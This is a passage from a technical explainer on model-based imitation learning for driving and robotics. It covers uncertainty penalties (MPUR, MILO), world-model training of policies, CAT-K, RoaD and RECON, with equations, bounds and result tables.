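2. Let the policy choose an action, draw z from p, and let the frozen model predict the next state. Continue from the predicted state in the same way for h steps.
3. Add up the costs of the predicted states, compute how the sum depends on each weight of the policy, and change the weights to lower it.

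The quantity to minimize is

Σ [ C(ŝₜ₊ᵢ) + λ · U(ŝₜ₊ᵢ) ], summed over i = 1 to h

where C is the driving cost, U the uncertainty penalty and λ its weight, which the researchers set to 0.5.

The hand-written driving cost is C = C_proximity + 0.2 · C_lane. C_proximity rises when another car enters a zone around the policy's car, and the zone gets longer with speed. C_lane measures how far the policy's car overlaps a lane marking.

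They compute U with dropout, a standard training technique that switches off random units of a network. A particular choice of units to switch off is called a mask, and each mask turns the dynamics model into a slightly different one. For the same states, action and z, the researchers compute the prediction under m masks and add up the variances:

U = Σⱼ Var( f₁(s, a, z)ⱼ, …, f_m(s, a, z)ⱼ ), summed over all outputs j

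The masked versions agree on familiar inputs because training forced them to, but they tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, where training imposed no such constraint. Disagreement between separately trained models can also be used to measure uncertainty. Because every operation in the formula is differentiable, the policy can be trained with the gradient of U to choose actions that make the predictions more certain.

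Some uncertainty is normal, and it grows with the number of steps ahead. The researchers therefore measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of U on the training data for each number of steps, and replace U by

max(0, (U − μ)/σ)

Suppose a model has only one output, the car's position, and μ is 0.02 and σ is 0.01. If three masks predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 meters, the variance is 0.01 and the penalty is zero. If they predict 6, 10 and 14 meters, the variance is 16 and the penalty is about 1,600, which is far larger than any driving cost. The policy can therefore focus on minimizing the driving cost where uncertainty is at or below average, but it incurs a very large penalty far outside that region.

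The penalty also has to exclude the ordinary unpredictability of traffic, or the policy would avoid other cars just because human drivers are hard to predict. The total variance of a prediction has two parts. The first is the variance across masks of the average prediction, which reflects a lack of data. The second is the average across masks of the variance caused by z, which reflects the different things drivers could do. Because all masks receive the same z, U estimates only the first part.

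### Gradients over many steps

Henaff and colleagues describe training over many steps as a key feature of their approach. An action that barely moves the car off course may look harmless one step later and still lead to a crash. When the loss includes later states and its gradient passes back through the model to the first action, the policy update accounts for that action's later effects.

The one-number system from earlier shows how large the effect can be. Deviations grow by 20 percent per step under the policy a = 0.7s and shrink by 20 percent per step under a = 0.3s. Suppose the cost is the squared deviation and the run starts 0.01 from zero.

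| Steps in the objective | Cost with a = 0.7s | Cost with a = 0.3s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 | 0.00006 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 0.00018 |

The two policies are almost indistinguishable over one step, but over 25 steps the cost of the bad one is more than 10,000 times as high. Success in the traffic experiments also rose sharply with longer imagined runs.

This works only if the model correctly predicts how deviations develop. It can't do that for the earlier pair of systems, because their recordings all have x = 0. A penalty could discourage a nonzero x, but the model still couldn't predict which action would bring x back to 0. The highway data are much better for this because they include thousands of ordinary drivers who followed at different distances, changed lanes and braked late.

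### Keeping the model responsive to actions

During training, q receives the true next state as input, so it can encode in the random vector z a change that the action caused. If a driver brakes, z can carry the information that the car slowed down, and f can then predict the next state without using the action. Such a model predicts recorded traffic well but is useless for training a policy, because the policy's actions hardly change its predictions.

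Henaff and colleagues counter this with z-dropout. During training, they randomly replace some of q's proposals with draws from p, which contain no information about the next state. In those cases, the model can learn the effects of braking only from the action.

Training policies with z inferred from the recorded future, instead of drawn at random, lowered the success rate from 72.1 to 30.8 percent with z-dropout and from 63.6 to 19.2 percent without it. This supports the idea that inferred vectors hide the effects of actions, and shows that z-dropout only reduces the problem.

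### What the penalty changed

In each test run, the policy controlled one car from the test set, starting at the speed that car had when it entered the recorded stretch of road. A run counted as a success if the car reached the end of the stretch without hitting another car or leaving the road. The table shows each method's results with the number of imagined steps that worked best for it.

| Method | Success | Mean distance |
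|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100% | 209 m |
| MPUR, stochastic model with z-dropout | 74.8% | 171 m |
| MPUR, stochastic model | 71.8% | 167 m |
| MPUR, deterministic model | 69.1% | 162 m |
| MPER, deterministic model | 63.7% | 157 m |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | 16.2% | 87 m |
| One-step imitation | 7.3% | 74 m |
| MPER, stochastic model | 4.6% | 70 m |
| No penalty, stochastic model | 0% | 17 m |
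| No penalty, deterministic model | 0% | 12 m |

Without the penalty, a policy trained in the model did worse than one that never steered. The reason appears in a second comparison, between the costs that the model predicted for two policies and how those policies drove in the test environment.

| Training | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 0% | 14.9 m |
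| With penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 73.5% | 168.8 m |

The policy that crashed after 15 meters had less than half the predicted cost of the other policy, so a team choosing by scores in the learned model would have picked it. They would have seen a warning in the uncertainty column, which can be computed without real trials.

The benefit of z-dropout is less certain. The success rate was 74.8 percent with it and 71.8 percent without it. This difference is no larger than the reported spread of 3 points for the better method, and each rate is an average of only three training runs. The gap was larger in the separate sampling test, at 8.5 points.

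### A hand-written cost, or matching the recordings

MPUR takes the dynamics and its measure of what is familiar from the recordings, but the researchers decided what good driving is, so it is not pure imitation. This lets MPUR learn from mediocre drivers, since the policy doesn't have to copy their choices, but any flaw in the hand-written cost becomes a flaw in the policy. Because the safety zone gets longer with speed, a policy could lower its cost by slowing down. Henaff and colleagues saw policies that slowed excessively and sped up only when another car came close. They prevented this by blocking the gradient through which slowing down lowered the cost.

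Their second method, MPER (Model-Predictive Policy with Expert Regularization), uses no hand-written cost. It starts from a recorded state, lets the policy drive in the model for h steps, and minimizes the distance to what really happened:

Σ ‖ŝₜ₊ᵢ − sₜ₊ᵢ‖, summed over i = 1 to h

Imitating trajectories instead of single actions needs no separate uncertainty penalty, because staying close to the recorded states also keeps the policy where the dynamics model has training data.

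With the deterministic model, MPER reached 63.7 percent, while one-step imitation reached 7.3 percent. Both learned from the same drivers without a hand-written cost, so this is the study's most relevant comparison for someone who has only demonstrations. It suggests that most of the benefit comes from training over multi-step rollouts. However, one-step imitation is a weak baseline here, because Henaff's group gave it neither action chunks nor synthetic recoveries.

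MPER reached only 4.6 percent with the stochastic model. It takes z from q, whose input includes the recorded next state, so the model can probably reproduce the recording whatever the policy does. The training loss is then low even though the policy learns almost nothing about its own actions.

### How far the test can be trusted

Even the best policy failed in a quarter of its runs, while people drove the same stretch, about 209 meters on average, without a collision. The test cars came from the same 45 minutes and piece of highway as the training cars, so the results don't show how the method would do on another road.

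The other cars in the test follow their recorded paths and don't react to the policy's car. If the policy brakes harder than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it, even though a person driving that car would have braked too. Henaff and colleagues think this probably makes the task harder than real driving. They used recorded traffic because simulating realistic reactions would require a policy that already drives like a person.

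Training in replayed traffic can even work better than training in a fully learned model. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) assumes that nothing the car does affects anyone else, so the method only has to predict the car's own motion and can take everything else from the recordings. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is false both in simulation and on real roads. Yet their agents clearly outperformed agents trained with a learned model of the whole scene. A plausible reason is that replayed cars, unlike predicted ones, never vanish or do something physically impossible, so the policy has fewer errors to exploit. But the policy can't learn how others respond to it, which matters when merging into a tight gap.

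Either kind of model also learns little about events that good drivers avoid. *ReSim* (2025), which describes a world model for driving, notes that collecting a varied set of hazardous maneuvers on real roads is infeasible. It adds data from other kinds of sources and transfers a reward learned in simulation. An uncertainty penalty instead keeps the policy away from such events, so the policy gets no practice at handling them.

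### Recovery by matching latent states

Later driving systems also have the policy practice over many steps, but the ones described here don't penalize the dynamics model's uncertainty. They tie the policy to the recordings in other ways, closer to MPER than to MPUR. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) separates world models used to train one policy from those used as general-purpose simulators. An early example of the first kind in urban driving is MILE, which learns a compact world model and a policy together from recorded demonstrations.

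*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) builds on this design. At every time step, the system computes two versions of a latent state, a vector of 512 numbers that summarizes the situation. One is an estimate from the recorded camera image, and the other is the world model's prediction from past states and the policy's own action. The training loss includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two and the difference between the policy's actions and the human's.

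The corrective signal therefore comes from the situation the expert reached next. If the policy steers badly, the predicted state moves away from the recorded one, and the gradient passes back through the world model to the actions that caused the divergence. At each step, the system randomly continues from either the predicted or the estimated state, so the policy also trains from states that no one recorded. The car doesn't need the world model after training.

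The researchers compared this policy with a cloned one that had the same network but no world model, in one town of the CARLA driving simulator. The policy with the world model completed 80 percent of its routes without a crash, compared with 30 percent for the clone. The clone also used average latent states instead of random samples, which complicates the comparison. Adding random sampling improved the clone slightly, but it still drifted and crashed. Popov and colleagues report that about ten times more data did not fix the problems with cloning either.

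They also overrode the steering with 30-degree turns lasting 0.3 seconds each. In the example they show, the clone hit the guardrail after the second disturbance, while the new policy finished the route. In a more realistic simulator, a version trained on 450 hours of real driving recovered from an added control lag of about 250 milliseconds. The team gives no numbers for those results and reports no road test.

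Each training episode lasts only 1.2 seconds. An error that takes five seconds to become dangerous incurs little penalty within one episode, so the method has to rely on small corrections adding up. The argument that closeness in latent space leads to recovery is also informal. The researchers assume, without proof, that the latent states form a smooth space in which the policy can move back towards familiar ones.

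### A label from the recorded future

Comma.ai makes openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that drivers can add to ordinary cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes how the company trains its steering policy in simulated drives based on real recordings. The procedure resembles DAgger, with a second network in place of the expert.

This network, called the plan model, can label the states that the policy reaches because its input includes one second of images and positions from later in the recorded drive. The policy receives only past data. The plan model predicts a path from the simulated car's current position to that later point. If the car has drifted half a meter to the left, the predicted path leads back to where the human driver ended up. Without the future input, the plan model shows no tendency to recover from a bad state.

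This partly answers the objection to labels from a generative model trained on the same demonstrations. The plan model still extrapolates outside the data, but the recorded future gives it information about this drive that the policy lacks. The approach works as long as the human's later position remains a sensible goal, which is no longer the case if the simulated car has missed an exit.

Goff's team tried two ways of producing the camera images. The first builds on Pomerleau's shifted pictures. It estimates the depth of every point in a recorded image and redraws the scene from a new position. Errors become visible as the car moves away from the recorded path, so the team usually keeps the shift below 4 meters. The second uses a world model to generate the video. The team compared versions with 250 million to 1 billion parameters and used one with 500 million, trained on 400,000 one-minute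 recordings.

In an unusual form of model exploitation, the policy learned to predict the right correction from flaws in the redrawn images, which depend on how far the program has shifted each picture. Images from a real road don't have these flaws, so a policy that depends on them would not detect that it is off course. The team limits the problem by adding noise to the features the policy extracts from the image, which caps the information passing through at about 700 bits. The cap leaves less room for incidental details, but unlike an uncertainty penalty, it does not detect states where the simulator is wrong.

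The world model is also subject to covariate shift, because it generates each frame from its own earlier frames and small flaws build up. To make the model robust to such flaws, the team added noise to the past frames in 30 percent of its training samples and trained it to predict a clean next frame, which they found essential. When the researchers commanded a sideways move of half a meter, the generated video still showed a somewhat smaller one. A policy trained on such images could learn to correct too strongly, because each correction is meant for a larger displacement than the images show.

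The team tested three policies with the same design in MetaDrive, a conventional driving simulator.

| | Cloned | Trained on redrawn images | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Held-out trajectory error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy had the lowest held-out error and by far the worst closed-loop results.

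The other two policies then steered real cars. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the policy trained on redrawn images and 40,026 with the one trained in the world model. The first was active for 48.1 percent of the distance and the second for 52.5 percent. This is evidence that a policy trained without expert queries can be useful on the road. It is little evidence of safety, because a human driver supervised every trip, a conventional cruise control handled the speed, and Goff and colleagues report no rate of dangerous errors. The road comparison also left out the cloned policy, and the small difference between the two tested policies could come from the roads people drove.

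Speed control may be a harder problem. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes training openpilot's model further in scenes reconstructed from recordings. When the shipped model controlled the simulated car, its planned speed gradually fell towards zero. The researchers corrected this by making the training target restore the speed of the human driver or the surrounding traffic when the policy lags behind and has no one to yield to.

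### Fine-tuning on the policy's own runs

If the recording contains the expert's next position, a program can calculate the action that leads back to it, without a plan model or a learned dynamics model. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) apply this to simulated road users. Their policy chooses from 2,048 short movements, each lasting half a second. The program can compute exactly where each movement takes a car, so it labels any state with the movement that ends closest to the recorded next position.

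Such a label makes sense only if the policy is doing roughly what the recorded driver did. If the recorded car turned left at a junction and the policy went straight on, the label would direct the policy back across the junction towards the left turn, which no driver would do. A method called CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K) avoids this during training. At every step, it takes the policy's K most likely movements and executes the one that ends closest to the recording.

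The policy drives freely when K = 1. As K rises to the length of the list, the method becomes ordinary cloning, and the run stays as close to the recording as the available movements allow. The table shows the effect on a score for how realistically the simulated road users behave (higher is better). All versions started from the same cloned policy.

| Fine-tuning | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
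| More cloning | 0.7590 |
| Free driving (K = 1) | 0.6361 |
| CAT-K with K = 5 | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K with K = 32 | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K with K = 64 | 0.7602 |

Training on the policy's own states is therefore not enough to improve it. When the labels were invalid, this training made the policy worse by far more than the best version of CAT-K improved it. CAT-K's gain is small by comparison, but it was larger than the gain from a model 14 times the size, even after the researchers tuned the cloned baseline more carefully.

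They also trained a policy for a single self-driving car. Fine-tuning with K = 3 lowered its collision rate from 5.7 to 4.2 percent and its off-road rate from 0.53 to 0.35 percent. Across the 880 test scenes, collisions fell from roughly 50 to 37, but runs off the road fell only from about five to three. Free driving lowered collisions almost as much but more than doubled the off-road rate. All of these tests were eight-second simulations based on Waymo's recordings.

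*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own runs as new demonstrations. Expert guidance steers the policy towards good behavior during these runs, and the policy then trains on them. The paper claims that this takes orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning.

The quality of the guidance limits the quality of the new demonstrations. *OPTED* compares its teacher program with a variant of RoaD that computes recoveries by hand-written rules, in a simulator with reconstructed scenes. Both methods improved on cloning, which *OPTED* credits to training on the policy's own runs. The teacher program did better with the same training budget, and it raised one policy's score from 26.5 to 41.8 percent. *OPTED* attributes the difference to runs that the recording doesn't constrain and to better labels, since the rules often produced poor or unsafe targets. The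 size of the gap deserves some caution because *OPTED* tested its own method against a version of someone else's. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) raises the related concern that, in both CAT-K and RoaD, states from the policy's own runs differ in how recoverable they are, and some give noisy corrections.

The table compares the methods by what replaces the expert's label.

| Method | Source of the correction | Penalty on model uncertainty | Tested on real roads |
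|---|---|---|---|
| MPUR | Hand-written cost | Yes | No |
| MPER | Recorded later states | No | No |
| NVIDIA's latent world model | Recorded actions and later latent states | No | No |
| comma.ai's simulators | Plan model that sees the recorded future | No, limits information instead | Yes, steering only, with a supervising driver |
| CAT-K | Movement that ends closest to the recorded next position | No | No |
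| RoaD | The policy's own runs under expert guidance | No | No |

If the correction comes from the recorded future, engineers don't have to define good driving, but the correction is valid only near the recording. A hand-written cost function applies anywhere, but its designers may leave something out, and the omission can be serious. *AXE* (2026) describes a driving policy whose training labels contain no information about traffic lights, and the policy's developers warn that it can drive through a red one. They fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning in AlpaSim, a simulator with reconstructed scenes, and kept it close to the cloned policy by penalizing the divergence between the two policies' actions. This penalty limits how far the policy can change, but it doesn't measure whether the simulator is reliable in a given state.

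Pushing the car off course and watching it return, as NVIDIA's team did, shows that a policy can recover from that push. *LaWanle* (2026) describes driving policies that recovered better from deliberate pushes after fine-tuning on recovery data. On 57 turns in AlpaSim without pushes, however, the fine-tuned policies did not measurably beat the control, and each left the road on 6 to 11 turns, compared with 1 for the control. A team should therefore also test whole maneuvers in which the policy makes its own mistakes.

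## Adding cheaper data: pessimistic imitation in a learned model

The driving methods above learn their dynamics models from the same people they imitate. That works with thousands of recorded drivers, but a few runs from one expert may not be enough to fit a model. Supplementary data, such as logs from older controllers or runs by trainees, can help because a dynamics model only has to learn what each action does, so the data doesn't have to show the best actions.

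*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) presents MILO (Model-based Imitation Learning from Offline data). A few expert state-action pairs show which states the policy should reach and what it should do there. MILO learns the dynamics from a large set of transitions produced by worse policies. It needs no expert queries, real trials or simulator.

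The two linear systems from the second section show how a bad run can help. The experts' recordings are identical in the two systems because x is always 0. Suppose a trainee once let x reach 0.2, with y at 0, and then did nothing. At the next step, x is 0.3 in system 1 and −0.175 in system 2. This one transition identifies the system, even though both experts would have acted instead. A policy trained in the fitted model of system 1 can then learn that a₁ = −0.3 returns x to 0 in one step, although no recording shows this correction.

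### The objective

MILO works in three steps:

1. Fit a dynamics model to the supplementary transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Construct an uncertainty penalty b(s, a) that is high for states and actions that are rare in those transitions.
3. Train a policy inside the model so that it visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, while avoiding the penalty.

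The third step solves

π̂ = arg min over π in Π of max over f in F of { E_model[ f(s, a) + b(s, a) ] − E_expert[ f(s, a) ] }

The first average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, and the second runs over the expert pairs.

The function f, called the discriminator, is a candidate cost function with values between 0 and 1, and F is the set of all candidates. The real cost of the task is unknown, so the inner maximum selects the candidate for which the policy's cost exceeds the expert's by the most. If the policy spends 30 percent of its time in the learned model on the hard shoulder and the expert spends none there, a function that equals 1 on the shoulder and 0 elsewhere gives a difference of 0.3. Once the policy has learned to stay off the shoulder, the maximum moves to the next largest difference. If no candidate gives a difference, the policy also matches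 the expert on the real cost, provided F contains it.

This comparison also trains the policy to recover. Unlike a cloning loss, it penalizes every simulated step the policy spends in a state where the expert would not be, and the policy can reduce that penalty by returning to the expert's states.

All of this happens in the model, so the objective needs the penalty b to discourage model exploitation.

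The version that Chang's group tested adds a third term to the objective, λ times the ordinary cloning loss on the expert pairs. They derive this term from a constraint that the policy must fit the expert pairs to within some tolerance. A deterministic expert always meets this constraint, so the constraint shrinks the set of candidate policies without excluding the expert's. Unlike the rest of the objective, the cloning term doesn't depend on the model.

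In practice, training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. The researchers convert each state-action pair into a long vector of features and average the vectors separately over the imagined pairs and the expert pairs. The best discriminator is a weighted sum of the features, with weights proportional to the difference between the two averages, so they can compute it exactly instead of training a second network against the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy inside the model, with f + b as the cost.

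### Why only the expert's path has to be covered

The guarantee requires a penalty that is at least as large as the harm the model's errors could do. Suppose that for every state and action, some known number σ(s, a) limits the error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, summed over all possible next states. This sum can't exceed 2. Chang and colleagues then set

b(s, a) = T · min(σ(s, a), 2)

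The factor T appears because a wrong next state could change the cost of the rest of the run, which is at most T.

This penalty makes the model pessimistic about every policy, meaning that a policy's predicted cost is never lower than its true cost. The proof works backward from the last step and shows that the penalty outweighs the model's error at each step.

The rest follows from comparing the learned policy with the expert's, which is one of the candidates. MILO chooses the policy with the lowest objective value, so its choice scores at least as well in the model as the expert's policy. The expert's policy scores worse in the model than in reality only because of penalties and prediction errors on the states and actions the expert actually visits, so errors elsewhere don't affect the comparison.

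The resulting bound has one term for each dataset. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

J(π̂) − J(πᴱ) ≤ 8T² · E_expert[ min(σ(s, a), 1) ] + 2T · √( log(2|F|/δ) / (2nₑ) )

The first term is the model's average uncertainty along the expert's path, and it shrinks as supplementary data accumulate there. The second term arises because there are only nₑ expert pairs. With T = 10, a million candidate cost functions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 expert pairs, it is about 1.9, out of a maximum possible cost of 10. Quadrupling the number of expert pairs would halve this term.

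The published proof appears to omit a factor of T in the first term. The quantities in its last step sum to 2T³ + 2T², but the printed total is 3T² + T. This doesn't affect the argument that only the expert's path matters, but the first term may grow faster with the horizon than in the stated theorem.

Chang and colleagues compare the second term with an older rate for cloning that grows with T². Foster and colleagues later derived a better cloning rate for discrete actions and a deterministic, realizable expert, of order T² log|Π|/nₑ when converted from runs to pairs. If F and Π are of similar size, this rate is lower than MILO's second term once nₑ is well above T² log|Π|. In theory, then, MILO's advantage is greatest when expert data are scarce.

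### What counts as coverage

For discrete states and actions, one density ratio measures how well the supplementary data fit the task:

C = max over (s, a) of d_πᴱ(s, a) / ρ(s, a)

Here d_πᴱ(s, a) is how often the expert visits state s and takes action a there, and ρ(s, a) is how often that pair occurs in the supplementary data. The first term of the bound depends on C divided by the number of supplementary transitions, so if the data match the expert half as well, doubling C, it takes twice as many transitions to keep that term the same. Chang and colleagues call a finite C partial coverage, which is a much weaker requirement than having data on everything that any policy might do.

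The ratio that Spencer and colleagues use for their Goldilocks regime has the expert's visits in the denominator, so it is small only if the expert also visits the states that the learner's mistakes lead to. MILO's ratio can be small even if the expert is flawless, but the other drivers must sometimes take the same actions as the expert in the same states, not just reach those states. If the expert brakes hard at a junction, and trainees drive through it every day but never brake hard there, C is infinite.

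Adding the demonstrations to the model's training data always makes C finite, provided the demonstrations include the next states. If expert transitions make up a fraction p of the combined data, C is at most 1/p. This guarantee is no better than the one for a model fitted to the demonstrations alone, because the larger C cancels the benefit of the larger dataset. Supplementary data improve the bound only if they also contain expert-like behavior.

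In continuous tasks, the expert and the trainees rarely visit exactly the same states, so C is often infinite. Chang and colleagues replace it with a relative condition number, which compares how strongly the two datasets vary in each direction that matters to the dynamics model. Suppose a car's loss of speed per step is proportional to its speed, and only the constant is unknown. Data at one speed are then enough to determine the constant for all speeds. If the expert always drives at 30 meters per second and the trainees at 10, the density ratio is infinite, but the relative condition number is 30²/10² = 9.

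That conclusion depends on the model having the correct form. Air drag grows with the square of the speed, so a linear model fitted at 10 meters per second would underestimate drag at 30 by a factor of three. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the true dynamics belong to the class of models being considered.

For continuous states, the theory also assumes that random noise of a certain size disturbs every coordinate of the next state. The penalty depends on the prediction error relative to that noise. An error of 1 millimeter gives a σ of at most 0.1 if the noise is 1 centimeter, but σ reaches its maximum of 2 if the noise is 0.1 millimeters, so the bound is useless for a nearly deterministic machine. This is one reason the bound doesn't conflict with the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, whose systems are deterministic and whose learner has no supplementary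 data.

### How cautious the theory is

In a task with few states, one can calculate the penalty by hand. If the supplementary data contain a state-action pair N times, Chang and colleagues use

σ(s, a) = √( (|S| log 2 + log(2|S||A|/δ)) / (2(N + λ)) ) + λ/(N + λ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows the result for 5 states, 2 actions, T = 10, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1.

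| Visits N | σ | Penalty b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (the cap) | 20 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| 99 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 999 | 0.070 | 0.70 |

The largest possible loss in one step of the task is 1, yet the penalty for remaining uncertainty is still 0.7 after 999 visits. Suppose that in some state the data contain the expert's action 9 times and a trainee's worse action 999 times. The penalty for the expert's action is then 7.2 higher, while the discriminator can add at most 1 for behaving unlike the expert. Other things being equal, the objective favors the trainee's action.

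The bound is just as conservative. If the data contain every pair on the expert's path 999 times, the bound's first term is about 56, even though the total cost of a run can't exceed 10. Reducing that term to 1 would take about 3 million visits to each pair.

Part of this caution comes from σ, which has to hold for all pairs at once and for any pattern of randomness. If an action always leads to the same next state, the model's actual error after 999 visits is 0.001, about seventy times smaller than σ. The rest comes from multiplying by T, as though every wrong prediction could ruin the rest of the run. In a recoverable task, a wrong prediction usually does much less damage.

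Counting visits is also impossible when states are continuous, because the same state almost never occurs twice. For their experiments, the researchers therefore trained several neural networks on the supplementary data, each starting from different random weights, and used the largest disagreement between any two of them:

b(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖gᵢ(s, a) − gⱼ(s, a)‖

where gᵢ(s, a) is the next state that network i predicts. For the predictions in the earlier MPUR example, this penalty is 0.2 when the networks predict 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 meters, and 8 when they predict 6, 10 and 14 meters.

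Ensemble disagreement can become small with a realistic amount of data, and a weight can scale it relative to the imitation cost. But it isn't a proven limit on the model's error, because networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. Pessimism is therefore no longer guaranteed and the bound doesn't strictly apply, so the case for the practical version of MILO rests on experiments.

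### What the experiments found

Chang's group tested MILO in 2021 on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For each robot, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded 100 of its runs, each up to 500 steps long. They also trained a worse policy and recorded 1 million transitions from it.

They then drew a very small number of individual state-action pairs at random from the expert's runs. On Humanoid, they used 100, a fifth of the number in one full run. They made the expert dataset this small because cloning can already imitate the expert on these tasks from a single complete run.

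MILO came close to the expert on three of the five tasks. On all five, it outperformed cloning from the expert pairs, cloning from all the data, and ValueDICE, which matches the expert's distribution without a dynamics model. Adding the supplementary data to the cloning set improved the clone, but not enough for it to imitate the expert.

To see how much the supplementary data matter, the researchers repeated the test with data from two weaker sources, a policy about half as good as the original one and a policy that acted at random. The table shows average scores over five random seeds, scaled so that the expert scores 1.

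| Task | Policy behind the original data | MILO, original data | MILO, data from a weaker policy | MILO, data from random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The weaker policy scored about 0.12 on Hopper and 0.25 on the other tasks. With data from that policy, MILO still matched the expert on Ant. It failed completely on HalfCheetah, where it did far worse than the weaker policy, and did about as well as that policy on Walker2d. Some results also varied widely between seeds. On Ant with random data, the spread was 0.52 around an average of 0.21.

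Chang and colleagues use the score of the data-collecting policy as a stand-in for coverage. This is unreliable, since in their own table policies that scored about 0.25 produced excellent data for Ant and useless data for HalfCheetah. The difference is probably because HalfCheetah's reward depends on speed, and a slow runner never reaches the states a fast one visits. The researchers can't confirm this because they didn't measure the density ratio or the relative condition number.

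A team can check coverage more directly before it trains a policy. If the demonstrations include next states, it can fit the dynamics model to the supplementary data alone and measure how well the model predicts the expert's transitions. This requires no trials and estimates the model's error on the expert's path, on which the first term of the bound depends. If the predictions are poor, the supplementary data don't contain what the expert does, and more of the same data may not help.

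In a separate test on Hopper and Walker2d, removing MILO's penalty made training less stable and generally worsened final performance, but the policies didn't collapse as MPUR's did. The difference is probably due to the objective. Without its penalty, MPUR minimizes only a hand-written driving cost, and nothing keeps the policy near states covered by the model's training data. In MILO, the discriminator and the cloning term both still pull the policy toward the expert's states, which the training data includes if coverage is good.

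When the expert data were increased to one full run, MILO also reached expert performance on Walker2d and Humanoid. This is weaker evidence for the method because cloning also does well with a full run. The experiments therefore support MILO mainly when expert data are extremely scarce and a million transitions from the same task are available.

The experts in these tests were also neural networks, and the policies received the robot's exact state instead of camera images. Chang and colleagues' published code covers only the five simulated robots and one family of policy optimizers, so a team with its own robot has to supply any other code it needs.

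### Later methods

MILO's results are now dated, and later methods have moved to images and to world models with a latent state. V-MAIL, also from 2021, trains a policy against a discriminator on imagined runs in a latent world model. It normally uses real trials to improve that model, but Chang and colleagues point to a version without real trials. In that version, the supplementary data come from various other tasks and the demonstrations from a new one, whereas in MILO both come from the same task.

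Two methods from 2023 work offline. CLARE learns a reward function from expert and mixed-quality data and makes it conservative where data are sparse. DITTO trains the policy to match the expert's trajectories in the latent space of a world model, much as NVIDIA's driving system does.

CMIL, which Kolev and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to MILO. It subtracts a penalty for ensemble disagreement from the discriminator's reward in a latent world model. Unlike MILO, it also collects new data by running the policy in the real environment.

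*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) points out a weakness in this combination. A cautious policy avoids states where the model is uncertain. If the same policy also collects the new data, those states stay out of the data and the model never improves there. Some of them lie just beside the expert's path, and a small disturbance in the real world can push the policy into them. The policy then has to recover where the model hasn't learned the dynamics.

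This differs from MILO's guarantee, under which only the expert's path matters, because the two analyses measure the model's error on different states. Chen's group bounds the learner's shortfall by how far its behavior in the model differs from the expert's, plus the model's error on the states the learner visits in reality. MILO's bound doesn't depend on those states because it assumes a penalty at least as large as the harm from the model's errors. Ensemble disagreement doesn't guarantee such a penalty. The assumption also fails if the real machine differs from the one in the recordings, for example because a motor has worn out.

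Chen and colleagues also show why accurate predictions in normal runs are weak evidence about recovery. If disturbed runs visit some state 50 times as often as normal runs do, the model's average error in disturbed runs can be up to 50 times its error in normal ones. If normal runs never visit that state, the error in normal runs puts no limit on the error in disturbed ones.

### Exploring where the policy can still return

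Chen's group proposes a method called RECON, which trains two policies in one world model. The main policy follows the cautious objective of CMIL and is the only one that the team deploys. The explorer exists to collect data. For each imagined step it receives the reward

D(s, a) + 10 · U(s, a) · G

where D is the discriminator's score for resembling the expert, U is the disagreement among ten versions of the model's prediction, and G is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates recoverability. The main policy's reward is D(s, a) − 10 · U(s, a), so it avoids the uncertainty that the explorer seeks.

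To compute G, the method runs the main policy for five steps in the model, starting from the state where an imagined run of the explorer ends. G is high if the main policy's behavior resembles the expert's again in at least one of the last three steps. The explorer therefore gets little reward for reaching a strange state from which the main policy can't recover.

The two policies take turns during each real run. In a run of 500 steps, the explorer acts in 15 windows of ten steps and the main policy acts the rest. Both add to the same training data.

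The table compares RECON with CMIL on eight simulated tasks, with the same demonstrations and the same number of real steps. Each trained policy ran both normally and with each action delayed by one or two steps. Results are averages over three seeds. The first two tasks use a reward score, and the others use the share of successful runs.

| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed | RECON, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
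| Hopper Stand | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker Run | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Drawer Open | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Faucet Close | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Handle Press | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammer | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% |
| U-Maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| PointMaze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

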